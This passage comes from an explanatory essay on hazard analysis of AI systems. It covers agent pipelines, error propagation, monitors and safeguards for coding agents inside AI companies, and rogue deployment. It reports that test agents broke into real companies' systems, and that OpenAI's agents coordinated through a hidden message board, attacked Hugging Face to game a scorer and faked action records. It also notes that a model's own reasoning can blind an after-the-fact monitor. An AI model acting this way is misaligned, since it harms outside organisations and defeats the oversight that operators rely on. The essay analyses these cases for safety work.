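Van Amsterdam and colleagues make this criticism of the FDA's earlier guiding principles on machine learning and change plans, which they read as centring on predictive performance. They want regulators and hospitals to look instead at how a model changes treatment and what happens to patients. Where a randomised trial is impossible, *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* recommends designing the trial on paper and reproducing it as closely as possible with existing records.

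Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. These reports can reveal a crash or a wildly wrong score, but probably not a self-fulfilling prophecy. When a type-B patient dies untreated after a low score, the model appears to have been right, and nobody has an obvious reason to file a report. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. For models that guide treatment, such measurement would have to include a record of who received treatment because of the score and who didn't.

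## Agent pipelines: models that act on each other's output

In a hospital, a nurse or doctor usually reads the score before it affects a patient, but in an agent pipeline, a model's output usually goes to another model. One model plans a job, others do parts of it, and another checks their work, so a mistake can pass through several models before a person sees it.

### The parts of a pipeline

Suppose a town's accounts office uses a pipeline of language models to pay its suppliers. A planner model divides the month's invoices into tasks. Worker models match each invoice to an order and prepare the payment. They have tools that search the town's records and send instructions to the bank, and they share a memory of suppliers' account numbers. A checker model reviews their work.

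| Part | Is it a controller? | Feedback that returns to it |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Yes, it directs the workers | Workers' reports and the checker's rejections |
| Worker | Yes, it acts on the records and the bank account through its tools | Tool results, such as "payment accepted" |
| Tools | No, they carry out commands and return readings | None |
| Memory | No, but it supplies part of each worker's process model | None, unless an agent corrects an entry |
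| Checker | Only if it can block a payment or send work back | The workers' output and, ideally, the original invoice |

"Payment accepted" means only that the bank received a valid instruction, much as the signal at Three Mile Island showed only that power had reached the valve. If the account number was wrong, the office may not find out until the supplier complains weeks later. Meanwhile the wrong number stays in memory, and every worker that pays this supplier repeats the mistake.

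### How errors add up

Suppose a job takes 20 steps, each step has a 1% chance of an error, and any error spoils the result. The job then succeeds with probability $0.99^{20}$, or 82%. If a checker catches and fixes a share $d$ of the errors at every step, the probability becomes

$$\big(1 - 0.01\,(1-d)\big)^{20}.$$

| Checker | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 37% |
| Catches half of the errors | 90% | 61% |
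| Catches 90% of the errors | 98% | 90% |

Workers that made a tenth as many errors would also reach 98% on 20 steps with no checker, so in this calculation a better model and a better loop can replace each other.

A similar calculation in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) assumes that workers' errors are independent, that one surviving error ruins the whole result, and that the checker is about equally likely to catch any error. The last assumption is doubtful if the checker runs on the same model as the workers. Suppose the checker catches 90% of ordinary errors but none that come from a misreading it shares with the workers. If four errors in nine are of the shared kind, it catches only half of all errors. Adding a second copy of the checker would raise this to 55%, not the 75% expected if all errors were equally likely to be caught, because the copy would miss the same shared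 errors. The success rate over 20 steps would rise only from 90% to 91%.

Checkers also reject good work. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, about 64% of 20-step jobs will include at least one false rejection, and staff may get used to overriding it.

The table's figures also hold only if the checker fixes each error before it does harm. Suppose the last of the 20 steps sends the money. If the checker reviews that step before the money goes, the chance of an error there is 0.1%. If it reviews the step afterward, the chance is 1%, the same as with no checker. The success rate for the whole job falls only from 98.0% to 97.1%, so the office could easily overlook the difference. If the checker reviews the whole job only after the payment, errors from all 20 steps can reach the bank, and the success rate is back to 82%. A late check can still correct the account number for next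 month's payment, but not for the one already sent.

### Experiments on how errors spread

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out the work and reviews it. Decentralised teams debate, and hybrid teams have both an orchestrator and some direct contact between workers. The researchers ran 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark, with the same tools and a matched computing budget.

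Teams scored much higher than single agents on some tasks and much lower on others. In financial analysis, centralised teams scored 63% and single agents 35%. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, single agents scored 57%, centralised teams 28% and independent teams 17%. Each step of the Minecraft task depends on the one before, and the teams used up their budget reporting things that a single agent could see at once.

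Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures, the study's best known, are meant to measure the extra work that poor coordination causes, and were estimated from the amount of text in the agents' transcripts. They are easy to misread as increases in the failure rate, and *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites them alongside a theorem about the probability of failure. Teams' failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of single agents. The effect also varied widely between tasks. The scores above imply that centralised teams cut failures by more than 40% in financial analysis and raised them by about two-thirds in Minecraft.

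A central hub can also spread errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports experiments in which errors soon reached nearly all the agents they would ever reach when the team had a hub or dense connections, and built up more slowly in decentralised teams. The two findings are compatible if the effect depends on what the hub does. An orchestrator that compares the workers' answers can stop a mistake, but one that accepts the mistake passes it on to everyone.

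How the receiving agent responds also matters. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested chains, fully connected teams and shallow hierarchies, and found that the risk of a downstream error depends on the actual exchange between sender and receiver. A message can raise or lower the receiver's risk, so an assessor can't use the diagram alone to determine the rate at which errors spread.

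*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on shared blind spots. The study inserted false information into six kinds of agent team answering questions that required several documents. Accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average when only one agent received the false information, and by 16 to 27 points when all of them did. Some of the extra damage is unsurprising, because the second condition put more false information into the system. But it also left no agent with an unaltered version to compare, as when a checker reads the same wrong account number as the worker.

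The arrangement of the agents made a large difference, even with the same model and the same false input. One small model lost 30 points of accuracy in a mesh of interconnected agents, but only 6 in a team that revised its work over a fixed number of feedback rounds. The largest of the three models started out the most accurate but still lost 21 to 33 points when every agent received the false information. All three were open models and the tasks were question answering, so the exact figures may not carry over to stronger agents that use tools.

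Yu and colleagues also tried to identify the agent where a fault began. Picking the agent whose output had changed most was right 43% of the time. Subtracting the changes each agent had inherited from those upstream raised this to 77%. Fixing the agent with the most abnormal output may therefore mean fixing the wrong one.

### Feedback that pushes an agent too far

The errors described so far were accidents, but harm can also grow because an agent responds well to its feedback, as Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) showed in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. In one experiment, a model rewrote social media posts to attract more engagement, using its earlier posts as a guide. The posts became more engaging and more toxic. In another example, an agent that has to pay a bill gets an error message about insufficient funds and moves money from an account it has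 no permission to use.

In these cases, the model changes its behaviour within a single run, without retraining, because the feedback covers only part of what its owner wants. A test with a single question and answer would miss this, so Pan and colleagues recommended running tests for more rounds and adding unexpected obstacles.

Two years later, agents worked on a single task for hours or days, so they received many more rounds of feedback and met many more obstacles. Some got around obstacles by breaking into real organisations' systems.

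### Test agents in real systems

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and revised its explanation. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company. Its instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access to the real internet. The instructions didn't list which systems were in scope, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models were off, as is standard in such tests.

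- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. In four separate runs it attacked the real company.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut it down on schedule. It went looking for the target and broke into unrelated systems, then stopped when it recognised a real company.
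- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task. The command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run, and also broke into an outside system.

The models started with a false process model, which feedback should have corrected. Unlike FirstEnergy's control room, where the alarms had gone silent, the models kept receiving evidence that the system was real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own, they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly recognised such signs in about 1% of its steps. Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now judges that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased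 towards carrying on with the task. It is unclear whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote. The model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no operator would read the answer.

To find out what would have stopped the models, Anthropic replayed parts of the transcripts with one thing changed.

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | A working way to end the task without penalty | Gave up within four turns every time, when replayed from the loss of its target |
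| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | Contact with the real site fell from 69% of replays to none |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of what was in scope | Stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the latest message, 40% if it was three turns old |
| Mythos 5 | Stronger hints that the internet was real | Little change in its actions |

The first two results are good evidence that position mattered. The research model had no way to stop, and Opus 4.7 had no information that the site was off limits. When Anthropic supplied what was missing, the same models behaved much better. The Mythos 5 results point more towards disposition, or what a model tends to do with the abilities it has. Mythos 5 obeyed a fresh reminder, but a few turns of its own activity overrode the reminder.

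Anthropic also tested different models in the same position. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did this only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This time they were right, so it is hard to know how they would act on the real internet. But such a large difference in the same test is strong evidence that the model matters as well as its position.

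Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated. That is very likely true, but the misconfiguration doesn't fully explain them. A much simpler program with the same open connection would normally have failed the exercise and stopped. These models kept going for between 10 and 34 hours and found ways around one obstacle after another, which took considerable capability. By contrast, simple devices were enough to cause the failure at Taum Sauk and the simultaneous disconnection of the data centres.

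The problem can arise without a misconfiguration. In a UK AI Security Institute test that deliberately allowed internet access, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Anthropic's own feedback was slow. The incident with the early Opus 4.6 happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August, after its first search had missed those transcripts. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

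Anthropic then tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. This blind spot is more troublesome than the shared one in the earlier arithmetic, because the model under review created it through its own account. The monitor would also have run too late to stop the software from being published.

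### A pipeline nobody designed

Each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single agent. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents worked together, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructed what the agents did between July 7 and 13.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. The agents installed software from a shared repository, and some discovered they could use the repository to leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents joined this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

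The agents had built themselves a pipeline, with the board as its memory. One agent became a planner and sent out hundreds of assignments, which other agents divided up and passed on. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to this planner. The agents also had conventions for vetoing or halting each other's actions, but used them to avoid getting in each other's way.

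Many of the agents couldn't solve their tasks as intended, because the software they had to attack couldn't be exploited through the specified flaw. Within hours of setting up the board, they found another way to produce the correct answers. But they believed an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any answer obtained by a shortcut. They spent days trying to fool this scorer, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and the answers the agents already had would have passed.

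This is the pattern Pan and colleagues described, on a far larger scale. The agents were pursuing a score and went around an obstacle, though this one was imaginary. Better information about the scoring, or a way to report an impossible task, might have removed the motive for this attack, but wouldn't have removed the agents' willingness to cheat. Unlike Mythos 5, these agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and most joined anyway because they thought it would help their peers. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly took part.

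A capability test of one agent would have underestimated the group. METR found that the agents together reached several milestones that they probably could not have reached alone, partly because some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks. But the agents had to be capable to find the channel and organise themselves through it. Their coupling was part of their position, but they had created it themselves, and no diagram drawn before the test would have shown it.

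The agents also damaged the feedback that people rely on. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent had faked the record of at least one action. The examples METR found were small trials, but it could not rule out having missed better-hidden ones. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, could not question the main model involved, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The dates OpenAI set for the investigation also excluded earlier activity, although OpenAI has said agents were using such message boards in training from May.

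### Enforcing constraints on tool calls

One way to protect a pipeline from an agent's false beliefs is to enforce rules outside the agent. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, January 2026) proposes using STPA to work out those rules.

One example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes and can list events, change them and send email. A user has an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues. There is no attacker, and each tool works as it should. The hazard comes from combining the tools, which lets private information from the calendar reach other people by email.

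Doshi and colleagues first identify the people affected and what they value. The user values privacy and the other attendees value timely notice, so the losses include exposed private information and late updates. They then look for behaviour that could lead to each loss and derive two requirements: emails must leave out private details unless the user authorises them, and the agent must promptly tell attendees about every change.

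A model may interpret such requirements loosely, so the next step is to turn them into rules that a program can check. The first becomes a data-flow rule that no email may contain information private to its recipient, even reworded. The second becomes an ordering rule that one email to each attendee must directly follow every change to an event. A separate program would intercept each tool call before it takes effect and apply one of four kinds of rule.

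- A blocklist stops unacceptable calls, such as an email that contains private data.
- A mustlist requires certain calls, such as the notices after a change.
- An allowlist lets safe calls through without asking anyone, such as the first notice to each attendee.
- Confirmation refers doubtful cases to the user, such as whether to include a private detail.

The program also needs information about which data are private and what each tool can do. Doshi and colleagues want every tool labeled with its capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and how far its output can be trusted. Because the program would ask for the user's approval only when a loss is possible, the user should get fewer requests and be less likely to approve them without reading.

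This correctly puts the check before the action. But the version of STPA that Doshi and colleagues describe leaves out the diagram of controllers and the four types of unsafe control action, and the full method would probably expose at least one remaining gap. As written, the second rule requires the agent to notify everyone of a change even if the calendar rejects it. The evidence is also limited to a formal model. A program searched every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed length and found leaks only when the rules were absent. Software to enforce the rules on a working agent was not yet available.

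The method suits agents with a narrow job. Doshi and colleagues concede that it is hard to write precise requirements for a general-purpose agent, and it is harder still for an agent told to break into systems. Still, a block on every address outside the exercise would have applied to Mythos 5 whether or not it identified its surroundings correctly. The message board would have been harder to prevent. OpenAI's agents wrote to it with only the permissions they needed to install software, so if someone had labelled the installation tool "read-only", the label would have been wrong and the messages would have gone through.

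## Hazard analysis of a coding agent inside an AI company

The incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI happened during tests, but AI companies also use agents every day to work on their own software. According to Fortune (2026), Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, and engineers deliver roughly eight times as much code as they used to. An agent in this position may be able to change the software that trains, tests and monitors AI models.

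In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues published a hazard analysis of a coding agent inside a generic AI developer, which they modelled on companies' public documents, laws and research on safeguards. They studied loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop an AI's changes to a company's code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm. They asked what could still go wrong, assuming that the company already monitors its agents, restricts what many of them can run, and has people review code before merging it into the shared codebase.

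Their control structure has four parts:

- Safety and security oversight can stop an agent or replace its output with a more trusted model's.
- The software engineer can instruct the agent, change its permissions or stop it.
- The agent writes code and runs commands.
- The codebase is the controlled process.

The hazard analysis used three methods. With STECA, an analyst checks whether the plan for a system includes all the controllers and feedback it needs. With STPA, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions, and with FRAM, for what happens when all the parts work acceptably but ordinary variations in their performance combine.

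### Powers without a named owner

STECA (System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) starts from a document that describes how people intend to run a system. AI companies don't publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues compiled one from safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. They broke it down into 21 control relationships and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public record was fairly detailed about monitoring and code review but much less so about who sets the rules.

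They could find no named owner for four actions:

- keeping the rules on what the model may access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator, which California law requires within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent

They also found that no one was responsible for the rules that several automatic safeguards enforce, such as the list of commands an agent may run without asking. If engineers add forty exceptions to that list over a year, a reviewer may approve each one for a good reason without anyone considering what all forty allow together.

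The study's most striking finding is that a senior safety officer can authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but nobody is publicly responsible for restricting a model that staff already use and depend on. The study slightly overstates this asymmetry when it says that no named person has the matching power to pull a model back, because its own table also lets that officer "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment when making decisions about scaling.

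Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a company may well have such a person and not have mentioned it. The gap is still worth closing. At Taum Sauk, the company had the warning it needed but didn't act on it.

### A correct command that comes too late

In their STPA, Carlucci and colleagues examined seven control actions. They highlight one, a stop command from the safety team that is correct but arrives after the agent has done the damage. This happens when the warning reaches the team late, or when it arrives in time but the company's decision procedure takes too long.

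Suppose an agent finishes a task at 10:00 that includes a harmful change to a shared configuration file. The engineer submits the change at 10:05, a reviewer approves it at 10:15, and an automatic system installs it on the company's servers at 10:20. The monitoring system flags the session at 10:30, matching the half-hour delay OpenAI has reported for its own monitor. The safety team confirms the problem, gets permission to act, and sends a stop command at 10:50. The command can't undo the change, because the agent finished its work 50 minutes earlier and the change is already on the servers. The team still has to reverse the change and anything built on it.

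The change was live before the warning arrived, so faster decisions would not have been enough. One of the study's constraints is that the company should slow the agent or hold its output until oversight catches up. Holding every change for half an hour would be a small delay for work that took a day but a large one for work that took five minutes, so a company would probably hold only the changes that are hard to reverse.

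Some checks already act sooner, such as the classifiers in the study's model that block risky actions during the most autonomous work. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor might eventually check actions before they happen if its delay falls.

### How ordinary work weakens the safeguards

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is a way to study how parts of an organisation affect one another when their work varies within normal limits. For example, an engineer may give vague instructions on a busy day, and a reviewer may be tired. Carlucci and colleagues described the company as six linked activities, including writing code with the agent, merging it, monitoring the agent and setting policy. They identified four patterns by asking what would happen if several activities were at the poor end of acceptable at the same time.

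Safeguards can loosen together. Exceptions to permissions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that never catch anything, and reviewers have more code to read in the same time. Each change is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressure to work faster. Suppose three independent checks each miss 10% of harmful changes, so that one in a thousand gets past all three. If each check's miss rate triples to 30%, 27 in a thousand get through, which is 27 times as many.

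Published figures show that people examine few cases themselves. Anthropic's staff reviewed about 30 summaries of flagged activity a week, according to an April 2026 report that Carlucci and colleagues cite. By August, the system was passing them about 50 agent runs a week, according to rud.is (2026). That may be enough if the automatic filters choose well, but staff can't judge the filters from the selected cases alone.

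There is also evidence that a safeguard can be missing for a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic ran contractors' exchanges with its models without its bioweapon filters for eleven months. The case did not involve coding agents, and it concerned one safeguard rather than several weakening for the same reason, so it makes the pattern more plausible without confirming it.

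A model upgrade can have a similar effect overnight. Staff set the monitoring thresholds based on the old model's behavior, but the new one may make different mistakes or be able to do more. The waterworks had this problem when its vendor installed a model that filled the tank faster than the radio could report the water level.

The next pattern involves the explanation a coding agent usually submits with its code, saying what the code does and why. A reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code matches it, and may not ask whether the change was a good idea. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this happens even to careful reviewers with plenty of time. They have no data from code review, but the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions about mammograms had a similar problem. A company could ask reviewers to read the code before the explanation, though this would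 take more time.

### When the agent's code becomes the standard

The remaining pattern is a feedback loop through the codebase. Suppose the agent tends to treat a second permission check in the company's services as redundant.

1. An engineer asks the agent to speed up a service. The agent removes the check and rewrites the test that required it.
2. The engineer submits the new code, with the agent's explanation that the check was redundant.
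3. The code passes the rewritten test, and a reviewer approves it.
4. The agent reads the codebase before its next task, finds a service without the check, and copies the design.
5. After many rounds, most services lack the check. A reviewer who compares new code with existing code sees nothing unusual.

A simple calculation, which is not from the study, shows when this loop matters. Let $b_t$ be the share of services without the check in month $t$, and suppose the agent rewrites a share $r$ of the services each month. It omits the check through its own bias with probability $p$, and otherwise copies a randomly chosen existing service. Reviewers catch and correct a share $c$ of the omissions. Then

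$$b_{t+1} = (1-r)\,b_t + r\,(1-c)\,\big(p + (1-p)\,b_t\big).$$

If reviewers judge new code by what is already there, they catch fewer omissions as omissions become normal. The last column of the table assumes that the share they catch falls from $c$ to $c(1-b_t)$. With $p$ at 5%, these are the shares of services that end up without the check:

| Omissions caught at the start | Reviewers keep a fixed standard | Reviewers judge by existing code |
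|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 17% | 21% |
| 10% | 31% | 47% |
| 5% | 49% | 100% |

Strong review keeps the loop harmless even if the reviewers' standard drifts, but with weak review a small bias can spread through much of the codebase. If the agent never copied existing code, the figure in the 10% row would be only 4.5%.

The loop is also slow. If the agent rewrites a tenth of the services each month, about 5% of services lack the check after a year in both versions of the 10% row. An auditor could not tell from that figure whether the share would eventually reach 31% or 47%.

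Human programmers also copy one another's mistakes, but they have different habits, and a colleague may put the check back. Copies of one model are more likely to share the same bias. Carlucci and colleagues propose keeping the tests and standards for judging an agent independent of that agent. In the calculation, this moves the company from the last column to the middle one. Catching 20% of omissions in the first place, rather than 10%, helps more, lowering the final share from 47% to 21%.

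According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, an automated Claude reviewer at Anthropic checks every proposed change before it can merge, and a retrospective analysis found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is useful, but if the reviewer and the agent both treat a check as redundant, the reviewer will miss the omissions that drive this loop.

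### An earlier account of the causes

Fillingham had also worked on an earlier study, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025). It treats people as the controller and the AI as part of the process they control, and lists what could go wrong in each part of the loop.

| Part of the loop | Example of a cause |
|---|---|
| People's decisions | They know they should switch the AI off but depend on it too much |
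| People's process model | They think the AI is less capable, or more capable, than it is |
| The AI and what it runs | The AI pursues goals its designers did not intend |
| Commands and feedback | A command or a warning arrives late, or not at all |

The two studies agree that safeguards can decay. Barrett and colleagues describe companies that relax a rule after a quiet period because they mistake luck for proof that the rule was unnecessary. Weaknesses build up until some event exposes several at once. Following Leveson, they argue that investigators should then examine how the organisation let its controls decay, as well as the event itself. They recommend regular audits and a review of the safeguards whenever the system changes. The review would address the upgrade problem directly, and the audits are better suited to catching slow drift.

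The two analyses differ mainly in how they treat an AI that works against its controllers. Barrett and colleagues include deception, such as a model that behaves well in tests and differently afterwards. FRAM assumes that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions, so none of Carlucci and colleagues' four patterns involves a strategic agent. Such an agent could make the patterns worse, for instance by giving reviewers explanations that are deliberately misleading rather than just wrong. But Barrett and colleagues consider only one simple loop in daily operation and leave out the layers of management above it, where Carlucci and colleagues found most of the missing owners.

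The studies agree, but this is weak confirmation because they share an author and a theory. Neither measured how often these problems occur.

### From candidate hazards to evidence

Carlucci and colleagues call their results candidates, which should not be read as a record of failures. They worked from documents describing how companies intend to work, although FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work. They chose not to rank the hazards, because any estimate of likelihood or severity from public sources would look more precise than it was. They also dropped two possible patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was an ordinary software quality problem.

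Language models helped with all three methods. For STPA, a model generated about 250 loss scenarios, which the researchers checked, and another instance grouped them into broader types. The researchers warn that using language models can skew what an analysis covers and doesn't guarantee a complete list.

Carlucci and colleagues are right that tests of a model alone would not have revealed these hazards, because such tests don't cover who approves exceptions or how long a warning takes. That doesn't show that the hazards are common or serious, but a company could find out from its own records. Carlucci and colleagues suggest measures including the delay between an alert and an intervention, the volume of agent-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions. The table adds others and lists results that would be evidence against each hazard.

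| Candidate hazard | Records to examine | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop commands come too late | Times of the action, the alert, the intervention and the merge | Staff usually intervene before a harmful change takes effect |
| Safeguards loosen together | Monthly counts of exceptions, retired monitoring rules and changes per reviewer | The safeguards stay steady or tighten as agents do more |
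| An upgrade outdates the monitoring | Problems found by staff, and whether the monitor also flagged them, before and after each upgrade | The monitor's share does not fall |
| Agent-written code becomes the standard | Who wrote each test, and flaws found by independent reviewers | Flaws are no more common where the agent wrote both the code and the tests |
| Explanations anchor reviewers | Reviews of the same changes with and without the explanation | Reviewers find as many flaws either way |

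OpenAI has published a little of this. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, its monitor covered tens of millions of coding sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. It flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is encouraging, though employees are most likely to report obvious cases, and a single figure can't show whether the monitor's performance changed after an upgrade. Four large developers took part in METR's pilot assessment of the risks from agents they use internally (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026), so at least some companies will let outsiders examine this kind of deployment. To detect drift, an assessor would need to repeat the same measurements over months, starting before the safeguards loosened.

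## Which risks come from the coupling and which from the model

Two thought experiments help separate the risks that come from a model from those that come from its place in a loop. The first is to swap the model for a better or worse one while keeping the loop the same, and the second is to change the loop while keeping the model. An extreme version of the first is to ask whether a much simpler program could have caused the same loss.

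The tests can't divide a risk into percentages, because a better model and a better loop might each have prevented the same accident. A fire likewise needs both fuel and oxygen, so it makes no sense to ask how much of the fire the oxygen caused.

Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, tested both swaps on teams of language models. In one task, sixteen clue cards together identify the right answer among twelve options, and no worker sees enough cards to find it alone. A program checks the workers' notes and pools them in one table. A small model was right 26% of the time with three workers seeing two cards each, and every time with four workers covering all sixteen cards. A model almost nine times as large, with the same number of calls but no pooling, scored 58 percentage points below the small model's best result because it never had all the clues in one place.

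The table applies both tests to the five cases.

| Case | Same loop, different model | Same model, different loop |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | A better program might notice that the buyers have gone, but programs that learn can also discover that holding back pays. | A hard limit on orders caps the loss, whether the program sending them is clever or faulty. |
| Grid control | A better switching controller overloads fewer lines, but a smarter dip counter that senses only its own site still can't tell what other sites are doing. | Different settings at different data centres would make it less likely that one fault disconnects them all. |
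| Clinical triage | A more accurate survival score does the same harm if the hospital still withholds treatment from patients who score badly. | The same score can do good if staff use it to decide whom to watch more closely. |
| Agent pipelines | Better workers make fewer payment errors, but only a capable agent could have broken out of a test and into a real company. | A check before the payment, or a test environment with no route to the internet, prevents the loss with the same model. |
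| Coding agents | A better agent makes fewer harmful changes, but monitoring that staff tuned to the old agent may miss the new one's mistakes. | Holding changes that are hard to reverse until the monitor reports gives a stop command time to work. |

Changing the loop helps in every row, but the comparison slightly favors loop changes. A designer can always prevent a loss by changing the loop, if only by disconnecting the model, which also removes its benefits. "Better" is also ambiguous, because a more capable model may not be better behaved.

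### What a better model changes

A more capable model removes the risks that come from its own mistakes, as long as it already has the information to avoid them. The simplest example is a controller that misreads a clear gauge. A better model can also make some of the structure around a weak model unnecessary. On three other tasks, Han gave larger models all the raw records. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained no more from a working structure than from a deliberately broken one, while DeepSeek V3.2 still gained a lot from the working one. The tasks were artificial puzzles with only ten runs per condition, but the results suggest that some apparent faults in a loop are gaps in a model's ability, and that a company can stop working around them after an upgrade.

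Upgrading the model does not fix a check that comes too late. The new model makes fewer mistakes, but each one still does its damage before anyone can respond.

Identical copies are also a problem that a better model doesn't solve. If the errors of $N$ forecasters have an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging their forecasts helps only as much as averaging

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

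independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. At that correlation, no number of copies is worth more than 1.5. A simulated market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% of a single copy working alone.

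Buying from several vendors may help less than it seems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. By the same formula, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. This probably overstates the problem, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster, human or model, wrong in the same direction.

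There is better evidence that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. This matters when one model checks another, because a checker tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Better models may still improve a checked pipeline overall. If a new worker model makes half as many errors, more errors get through in total only if the checker misses more than twice the share it missed before.

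People's reactions to a better model can cancel out the improvement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) warns that as models' mistakes become harder to find, people will leave more of the checking to other models, while the mistakes different models make become more alike. Suppose a coding agent makes a harmful mistake in 2% of its changes and reviewers catch 80% of these, so 0.4% of all changes are harmful and get through. Its replacement makes a quarter as many mistakes, but reviewers trust it and catch only 10% of them, so 0.45% get through. If the company also gives the new agent five times as much work, the number of harmful changes that get through rises more than fivefold.

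Carlucci and colleagues list a hazard that fits this situation well, in which safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy. Under their constraint, the company must detect the mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones can cover.

Whether more sophisticated agents help can also depend on the capacity of the resource they share. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven small language models repeatedly decide whether to use a shared resource, such as a set of charging points. When there was room for fewer than about half of them, diverse agents that learned from experience overloaded the resource more often than simple, identical agents did. When there was room for more, the diverse agents hardly ever overloaded it. The comparison favours the simple agents,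 however, because they chose at random with odds Johnson had set to match the capacity, which the learning agents never saw. Diversity and learning are also not the same as greater capability. Still, because the result reversed as capacity changed, testing one agent alone may not reveal whether a fleet of them will be an improvement.

Other risks exist only because the model is capable. In February and March 2026, METR assessed whether agents inside four large AI developers had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could have started a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected this limitation to weaken substantially within months. A simple script with the same permissions would pose no such risk. Capability alone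 isn't enough to create the risk, though, since newer Claude models were less likely than Mythos 5 to take severely harmful actions in the same simulated exercise.

### Agents that change their own position

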